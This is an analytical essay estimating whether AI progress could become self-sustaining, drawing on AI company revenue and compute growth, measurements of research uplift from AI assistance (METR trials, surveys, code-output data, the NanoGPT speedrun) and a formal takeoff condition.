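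The combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when each grows at a steady rate, because the fastest-growing company makes up an increasing share of the total. If one company starts at 10 and triples each year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 11 to 40 to 190, growing 3.6-fold and then 4.8-fold. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so their combined growth would have accelerated even if both had kept to those rates, and the acceleration doesn't by itself show a loop with a gain above one.

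Todd's test was whether Anthropic would keep growing as fast once it was larger than OpenAI. In the third quarter it slowed, and both companies grew at a rate that would multiply revenue roughly fivefold in a year. Their combined revenue rose by about 47 percent that quarter, after rising by about 75 percent in the second. The combined figures are rough because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. One quarter of slower growth is only weak evidence against acceleration.

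A better estimate of t would need a change in compute that was unrelated to demand. For example, if a grid connection problem made a data centre open six months late, the company could be able to compare sales of the products that were short of capacity with sales of those that weren't. A company could also ration compute among its products at random. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an estimate of this kind.

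### The economic terms in the takeoff condition

Cunningham and colleagues combine the reinvestment loop with the loop in which AI improves algorithms. In the notation used so far, where β is the drag from rising difficulty, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

a_C · c_A / β + y · (c_T + c_D) + y · c_A · (a_E + a_K) / β > 1

Each letter other than β is an elasticity:

- y is the response of economic output, or of one company's revenue, to AI capability.
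- c_A, c_T and c_D are the responses of capability to algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data.
- a_C, a_E and a_K are the responses of the rate of algorithmic discovery to capability, experimental compute and inference compute.

The first term is the returns-adjusted gain of AI research with no extra money coming in. In the second, better models earn money, which buys training compute and data for even better models. This works even without algorithmic progress. In the third, the money buys compute for research, which leads to better algorithms and then better models.

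A weak economic loop can turn a fading feedback loop into a takeoff, so an estimate that leaves out money could miss one. In the fading example from the first section, feedback is 0.6 (a_C of 1.2 times c_A of 0.5) and drag is 0.7, so the first term is 0.86. If y is 0.2, c_T is 0.5, c_D is 0.1, and a_E and a_K add up to 0.4, the second term is 0.12 and the third is 0.06, for a total of about 1.03. All of these numbers are invented.

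If compute raised revenue only by making models better, t would equal y · c_T, which is most of the second term. Friar's figures would then put the second term above one, and the company would accelerate even without the other terms. The bakery explanation makes that hard to believe. Cunningham and colleagues also assume it isn't so, because their formula holds only if neither the second term nor the direct effect of past algorithms on new ones is self-sustaining alone.

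Their other main assumption is that spending keeps pace with output, so if output rises by 1 percent, the amount of compute and data added each year also rises by 1 percent. This rules out both rising chip prices and investors suddenly doubling a company's budget or cutting it off. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that y could instead stand for the extra budget that a capability gain brings in, including money from investors. That fits OpenAI better, but y then depends on investors' mood as well as on technology.

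The formula requires five elasticities that the research loop alone doesn't, and y is probably the least certain. Revenue at AI companies has responded strongly to capability, but the wider economy has hardly responded yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. So y may be large for a single company but close to zero for GDP. For now, Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic terms out of their numerical estimate, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower.

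### Growth and limits of the compute supply

The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. That is about 3.3-fold a year, close to OpenAI's pace. A gain of exactly one would produce a constant doubling time, but so would a gain well below one with investors putting in steadily more money.

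A single company can get more compute by outbidding others, but the whole industry can't. If chip factories and power stations are already running at full capacity, extra spending raises prices. When a 1 percent rise in spending brings only 0.5 percent more new compute, the loop gain is half of t. There are signs of a shortage. Todd estimates that the price of renting compute historically fell by about 30 percent a year, but rose by 30 percent in four months in early 2026. Anthropic's costly short-term contracts suggest that compute was still scarce in the autumn.

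Electric power is one limit on further growth. If OpenAI kept tripling every year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, it would pass 30 gigawatts in 2028 and reach about 460 in 2030, close to the average electricity use of the entire United States. The tripling therefore has to stop within a few years, whatever the value of t.

Local opposition has held the industry back less so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. The $85 billion is less than a tenth of Anthropic's commitments alone, though the cancellations in early 2026 suggest that resistance may be increasing.

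Debt is harder to see because other companies owe most of it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains that Anthropic's promise to pay allows the owners to finance the buildings. How much compute the company can add therefore depends partly on how far lenders trust a five-year-old company.

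The size of the economy ultimately limits AI revenue. OpenAI told investors that it ended September 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion. If that tripled every year, it would reach $109 trillion in seven years, roughly today's world output. Revenue can keep growing at such rates only if AI makes the economy grow much faster. Davidson and colleagues explain how it might. In an ordinary economy, reinvesting output buys more machines for the same number of workers, and each additional machine adds less. If AI can do the workers' tasks, reinvestment also adds AI workers, and the diminishing returns weaken or disappear. But if some tasks still need people, those tasks limit output, and each extra AI worker adds less than the one before.

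### What the GATE model implies about investment

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, simulates this larger loop. One part converts spending on chips and research into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A second part assumes that larger training runs let AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and that the amount of inference compute determines how much AI labour is available. The third is a growth model that divides output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI to make people as well off as possible over time.

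With standard settings, the optimal investment in AI in GATE is far larger than what companies actually invest, and it comes early. Labour earns around half of the world's income, tens of trillions of dollars a year, so automating even a modest fraction of tasks would pay for an enormous number of data centres. Investors in the model foresee this and start building long before the revenue arrives, limited mainly by the extra cost of expanding quickly.

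GATE therefore shows that spending far ahead of revenue can be sensible, so OpenAI's losses don't alone prove there is a bubble. It is less useful for forecasting spending, because it takes as given how much compute is needed to automate most work. Real investors don't know that amount, or whether any amount would be enough. Their uncertainty may be the only reason actual investment differs from the level that is optimal in the model.

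### Engine or credit cycle

The argument that revenue can keep paying for more compute rests mainly on Anthropic. Forlini reports that in the second quarter the company earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it is profitable if accounting charges are excluded, since it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. On this view, customers pay for Anthropic's operations, and investors' money is a reserve that lets it order compute early.

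Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 also assumed slower growth than the company has had recently. PitchBook (2026), which analyses investments, estimated that this valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Reaching that from the third-quarter pace would take growth of about 50 to 60 percent a year, whereas Anthropic had just grown by 47 percent in three months. The revenue target has since risen, because by November Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its stock market listing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

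The case for a credit cycle starts from a mismatch, which Kahn emphasises, between Anthropic's obligation to pay for much of its compute however little its customers use and the freedom of many customers to cut their usage or leave at short notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in future revenue under contract. The mismatch could hurt the company even if no customers left. Compute cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter, when revenue was $11.6 billion. If it committed to tripling that spending and its revenue then rose by only half, compute would take 97 percent of revenue.

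Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with compute, invest in it and buy its products. When a supplier's investment comes back as payment for cloud services, the supplier's sales rise, its shares may rise too, and it can afford to invest more. The same links would spread losses if confidence fell. Investors already have some reason for caution. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an annualised revenue figure in October that was $20 billion below the one it had given investors a month earlier. Price competition also puts pressure on revenue. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, and price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

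Anthropic's accounts look more like a loop in which revenue pays for more compute, and OpenAI's look more like a credit cycle. But both companies rent from many of the same suppliers and raise money in the same markets, so a loss of confidence in one would raise costs for the other. If investors pulled back, companies would stop placing new orders long before they switched off any chips. Existing data centres would keep running, probably at lower rents, and a laboratory with cash could train its models more cheaply for a while. Compute would still grow for a year or two as earlier orders arrived, and then growth would slow sharply.

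## AI that helps do AI research: how large is the speed-up?

AI systems do a growing share of the research at AI laboratories. Research uplift is the factor by which AI assistance raises a researcher's useful output, so an uplift of 2 means a researcher gets as much done in a week with AI as in two weeks without it. Estimates since early 2025 range from slightly below 1, where AI slows people down, to about 4. Better models account for some of that range. The rest arises because the studies cover different people and tasks, and several measure different quantities under the same name.

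### How bottlenecks shrink a gain

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. AI helps more with some phases than others. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what researchers' coding agents produce.

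When AI can improve only one of two equal steps, the overall gain is at most twofold. This limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, applies to working time as well as to compute. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and each result needs fixed amounts of code and other work. A result that once took ten days would take 5.6 days if AI made coding eight times as fast, and five days if coding took no time at all. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case in which human review of code became the new bottleneck once Claude, the company's family of models, was writing much more of it.

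Researchers can get past the limit by reorganising their work. Someone who would once have spent two days thinking about which of five designs to build can build all five and test them. Economists often represent this kind of flexibility with a Cobb-Douglas production function:

output = (code)^s · (other work)^(1−s)

Here s is the share of time that coding took before AI. Extra code always helps in this model, though by less and less, so there is no ceiling. With s at one half, the two assumptions give these uplifts:

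| Speed-up in coding | Fixed proportions | Cobb-Douglas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 8 times | 1.78 | 2.83 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

The choice of assumption makes little difference to the estimated speed-up from a modest coding tool, but it changes the estimate fivefold for a very good one. Neither column accounts for a shortage of experimental compute, and testing five designs takes about five times as much compute as testing one.

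### The 2025 trial and its follow-up

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. If the finished work was equally good, that is an uplift of about 0.84. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

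The tools in that trial are long out of date, and the participants were maintaining software rather than doing AI research, so the slowdown is poor evidence about an AI laboratory in 2026. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect people believed the tools had and the measured effect is more useful, because most later estimates rely on people's beliefs.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. Both groups took less time per task with AI on average, but both confidence intervals included zero. The estimated reduction was 18 percent for the returning developers (from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more) and 4 percent for the new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

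In February 2026 METR explained why it didn't trust these numbers. Some developers declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

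Leaving just a few tasks out of a study can hide a large uplift. A developer might have nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one twenty-hour task that AI finishes in two hours. Using AI for everything would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer keeps the long task out of the study, the researchers will find no uplift.

Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it unclear how many hours to record for either task. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but the trial provides very little evidence of how much faster. Measuring the speed-up also gets harder as AI improves, because the people AI helps most have the most to lose by joining a control group.

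### What people report

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. It asked how much faster AI made their work and, separately, how much more valuable it made their output. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, which METR asked about in three different wordings.

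The speed-up measured in time saved can be much larger than the increase in the value of the work, because researchers use AI for tasks that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. Suppose a researcher spends 39 hours of a week working as before and one hour having AI build a data dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The same tasks would have taken 79 hours without AI, so the speed-up is nearly 2. But if the dashboard is only as useful as two hours of ordinary work, the value of the week's work rose by 2.5 percent. Anthropic reports an extreme case from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were clearly useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they were worth less than four years of research.

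Value is the relevant quantity for the loop in which AI improves AI, but it is also harder to judge. METR's respondents put their value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025, in the middle of the period when the first trial recorded a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but the mismatch is a reason to discount the 2026 answers. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the lowest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could check the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

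Anthropic's employees gave higher figures. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The result appears in the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Anthropic asked about projects people would have worked on anyway, which should in principle exclude the dashboards. METR suspects that respondents to such polls nevertheless think of the tasks they now do with AI. Anthropic itself expects the true figure was somewhat lower than four.

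An earlier Anthropic survey drew sharper criticism. The company's February 2026 risk report used answers from fewer than 20 employees to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It added that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could replace researchers, which the report's argument did not account for. METR agreed with the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests.

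The poll of 130 addressed the problem of sample size. METR has since recommended that companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers as well as the people using the tools. A manager who compares teams may have a better view of what got finished, though managers can also be enthusiastic about the tools.

### Eight times as much code

Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's memory. The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged into the company's shared codebase per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It rose to 2.5 times that level by the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement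 of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines and not their value.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies an uplift above 2. In the Cobb-Douglas model, if code output rises by a factor of M and nothing else changes, overall output rises by a factor of M^s, where s is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If M is 8 and s is one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. If s were 30 percent, the uplift would be 1.87, and it exceeds 2 only if s is more than a third. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what colleagues and others considered reasonable.

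A more general model drops the Cobb-Douglas assumption about how well code substitutes for other work. Let ε be the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if research needs fixed proportions of code and other work, one in the Cobb-Douglas case, and higher if code can easily replace other work. If G is the speed-up per hour of coding and researchers divide their time to get the most research done, the uplift U and the increase in code M are

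U = [s · G^(ε−1) + 1 − s]^(1/(ε−1))

M = G^ε / U^(ε−1)

Since M is known to be 8, each value of ε determines both G and U. Kwa's results with s at one half are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

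The estimated uplift barely depends on how easily code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extraordinarily fast, which would free nearly all their coding time for other things. If it is a good substitute, they shift their time into coding, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same eightfold increase. The estimate is this stable partly by luck. For values of ε near one, the correction to the Cobb-Douglas answer is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M, the increase in code output, is e², or about 7.4. If the observed increase had been 3 or 30, the estimate would have depended more on ε.

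With fixed proportions, non-coding work is a strict bottleneck. If it takes half of researchers' time, they can use at most twice as much code, however quickly they can produce it, so an eightfold increase is impossible. Kwa concludes that the bottleneck isn't strict, but someone confident that it is could instead conclude that most of the new code isn't helping research. The code count alone doesn't show which conclusion is right. Data on how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would help, because each elasticity in the table corresponds to a different division.

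### The dispute over what the lines are worth

Kwa takes seriously several reasons the uplift might be below 2. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, the finished changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when developers could use AI. Dividing the eightfold figure for code output by 1.83, a value near the middle of that range, leaves 4.4 times as much code as before and an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models don't seem much wordier.

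Some code also works but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a complete rerun of a project's statistics for one sanity check and a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. The model allows for diminishing returns, but it assumes that people spend their time where it helps research most. They may instead build things with AI because they enjoy it. Some of Anthropic's code goes into products, which can be a sensible use of engineers' time without speeding up research.

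Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa quotes a colleague, Nate Rush, who finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks one metric can't support so much confidence. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8. In the Cobb-Douglas model, that would be an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worries more about who counts as a contributor, since Anthropic includes anyone who has written code in the past twelve months.

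Rush's objection is hard to answer from public data, since modest corrections for length and usefulness would take the result below 2. Both corrections could be measured. Anthropic could have a model strip every unnecessary line from samples of its old and new code, check that the programs still worked, and compare how much was left. But Kwa's estimate also has a downward bias, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. Even a speed-up of 1.3 on the rest of the work would raise the estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

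### Research decisions compared with human choices

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in research. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, all from research sessions between January and March 2026. Various Claude models were given the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also told how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64 percent.

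These percentages don't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because the 129 cases were selected so that the human had chosen badly in every one. In a separate set of 127 cases where the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds of case were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42 percent of comparisons overall, but nobody has published how common each kind is. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence because every model faced the same cases, although a judge from the same family may share the models' blind spots.

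Claude does much better when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely on code that a laboratory has already optimised.

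In a longer experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

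### The NanoGPT speedrun and the expenditure horizon

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun offers a harder test, because people have already found the easy improvements. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight specified chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and an AI set the 72nd.

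We can't tell from one record how much AI contributes per dollar, and people are more likely to publicise successes than failures. METR therefore proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which compares an agent and a human researcher given the same budget for an optimisation problem. With a small budget the agent usually gets further, but it runs out of ideas sooner. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the human catches up. The budget covers experiments as well as labour or AI use, so an agent can't look efficient by using a lot of compute.

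To estimate how much human work an improvement takes, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records, which had taken about 24 hours each and improved the time by 9.8 percent in total. The interviews and a model's estimates of the effort behind other records suggested that a 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then started six models from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds, gave each 32 chips, and let them spend up to $10,000 over five days.

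The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random variation in running times and vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 had an expenditure horizon of $2,300, with an improvement of about 1 percent, and Opus 4.8 had one of $3,300, with an improvement of about 1.5 percent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the ideas, but only 50 to 60 percent of the speed-up, and described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One exception was GPT-5.5's overhaul of how data reached the chips, which the maintainer liked best.

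METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of time into the contest, so these agents working alone added very little. The horizons depend heavily on the price assigned to human progress. At $1,000 per 1 percent of progress, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. The ranking of models is more robust than the dollar figures. The method leaves out people and agents working together, which is how most laboratories use AI. The contest also has a clear score, which much of AI research lacks.

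In September, METR (2026) evaluated a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, using a limited-budget version of the speedrun, an open-ended research task and information from Anthropic. By November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, largely because of its speedrun performance, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. If agents eventually outperform people at every budget, the two cost curves will never cross and the expenditure horizon will no longer exist. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated research.

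### How much laboratories use AI

OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use AI than about how much they gain from it. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that the median researcher's output from its coding agent, Codex, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation was using over $600 of AI a day at public prices, and OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

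These figures measure AI usage, not how much it speeds up research. Three agents running in the background might do the work of three colleagues, or they might be retrying the same failed test. OpenAI presumably expects some benefit from usage priced at $600, which is half a day's wages at METR's rate of $150 an hour, but its own cost is probably below the public price. Experiments per researcher also reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI cautions that its compute had grown as well, so AI may not explain the increase.

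OpenAI's data on finished tasks come closer to measuring the speed-up. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January at most levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that needs one correction may still save most of a day, but it may save very little if the researcher has to reconstruct everything it did to make that correction.

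### From one researcher to a whole laboratory

Progress depends on compute as well as researchers' work, so doubling what researchers get done isn't enough to double a laboratory's pace. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45. If compute is unchanged, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 gives an overall speed-up of 1.77, the more cautious 2.5 gives about 1.66, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

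This removes much of the apparent conflict between Kwa's estimate and the Mythos Preview system card, which put the AI-driven speed-up "well short of" a sustained doubling. But it doesn't fully reconcile that assessment with the card's own staff poll. An uplift of 4 would imply an overall speed-up of about 2.1, so Anthropic must have discounted its employees' answers or given compute a larger role.

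In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also judged that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as well below the company's human researchers and its effect on the pace of research as in line with existing trends. Neither judgement rules out a large uplift, because an AI can be far from replacing researchers and still make each of them twice as productive.

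METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to an outside measurement of the whole speed-up. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is that the models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Without that share of the increase, the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one, which implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.6.

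The 1.6 is close to Kwa's estimate of 1.66, and the two were derived almost independently. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since one figure depends on a guessed exponent and the other on a guessed share. The 1.6 also leaves out part of AI's total effect, because AI was already helping during METR's baseline period. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

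Anthropic's own statements show how much a small difference in the estimated speed-up can matter. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, but no method available in 2026 can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

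## AI that helps do AI research: would the speed-up sustain itself?

An uplift of 2 or 3 makes research faster, but the speed-up may not sustain itself. If AI tripled every researcher's output and the uplift then stayed at three, progress would jump, then slow down as discoveries got harder. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the uplift would have to keep rising as models improve, and rise faster than discoveries get harder.

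### Three factors

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition with three factors. They combine human researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers into one quantity, research effort, and assume that all of it improves algorithms in the same way. Acceleration is then self-sustaining if

(g_A / g_R) · u · c_A > 1

- The returns to research, g_A/g_R, are the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
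- The response of research effort, u, is the proportional rise in effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks.
- The response of capability, c_A, is the number of ECI points that models gain when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7.

The product is the gain adjusted for diminishing returns, and its first factor already accounts for research getting harder. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of efficiency, A, is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β), where R is research effort. That rate stays constant only when λ · g_R equals β · g_A, where g_R and g_A are the growth rates of R and A. So while progress is steady, g_A/g_R equals λ/β, and there is no need to measure λ and β separately. If progress is speeding up, g_A/g_R underestimates λ/β because efficiency has not yet caught up with the extra effort.

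Researchers estimate g_A by comparing how much training compute successive models needed to reach the same performance. Research effort is harder to measure because its inputs have different units. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of staff, experimental compute and research inference, weighting each by its share of spending. If a laboratory spends its money well, one more dollar brings the same benefit whichever input it goes to, and each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. There are no public data on what laboratories spend on inference for research.

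The second factor is the hardest to estimate. Uplift surveys give a rough figure. The alternative is to estimate how much extra inference compute would be as useful as one more ECI point, then multiply that by inference's share of the research budget. Older estimates imply that one point is as useful as 15 to 30 percent more inference compute.

For the third factor, a regression of ECI scores on the natural logarithm of training compute gives a coefficient of about 6.5, or 4.5 points per doubling of compute. Using this number for algorithms assumes that doubling their efficiency raises ECI scores as much as doubling compute does.

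### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the returns to research are 1. With a capability response of 6.5, the threshold for u is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if that upgrade had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

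To see how far away this is, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 and assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave none. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is a compound increase of about 9 percent per point. The returns-adjusted gain is 1 · ((ln 4)/16) · 6.5, or about 0.56.

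A gain of 0.56 is below the threshold, but if it stayed at that level, the feedback would still eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.56)) as the same growth in outside inputs would produce alone.

### Changing the inputs

The threefold figure for algorithmic progress covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a tenfold estimate for AI software as a whole, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, but they don't put it into their formula. Using it would raise the returns to research to ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the gain to about 1.2. Whether the loop passes the threshold therefore depends on which of the two published estimates goes into the formula.

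The tenfold estimate fits poorly with the other inputs, though. At 6.5 ECI points per factor of e, tenfold algorithmic progress would add 15 points a year. Growth in training compute, historically four- to fivefold a year, would add about 10 more, for a total of about 25. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over more than a year, which is closer to the total of about 17 points a year implied by threefold progress. If algorithms do improve tenfold a year, the capability response is probably well below 6.5, and the gain is below 1.2.

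The fourfold uplift probably makes the gain too high as well. By Anthropic's own account it is probably an overestimate, and it measures only what people get done, whereas research effort includes experimental compute, which AI assistance does not multiply. Greenblatt's rule of thumb reduces it to an overall speed-up of about 2.1. Putting that into the formula gives these results:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain with fourfold effort | Gain with 2.1-fold effort |
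| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 3.5 times | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 10 times | 1.18 | 0.65 |

The calibration also pairs an uplift reported for Claude Mythos Preview with the ECI score of a different model, Opus 4.8. Research effort may be growing more than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. If inference were 5 percent of research spending and kept growing at that pace, the returns to research would fall from 1 to 0.73. The 5 percent is a made-up figure, and the pace can't last, because a share above 1 percent can't grow a hundredfold.

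The gain may be higher than the table shows, mainly because 9 percent is an average over 16 points and the recent response could be above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If uplift went from 1 to 1.3 over the first eight points and from 1.3 to 4 over the last eight, the recent response would be 14 percent per point, and the gain would be 0.91 instead of 0.56.

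Inference spending suggests the opposite. If one ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 percent more inference, inference must take up between half and all of the research budget to reach the 15 percent threshold. This exchange rate comes from 2023 and may be out of date, but even at double the rate, inference would have to take up at least a quarter of the budget.

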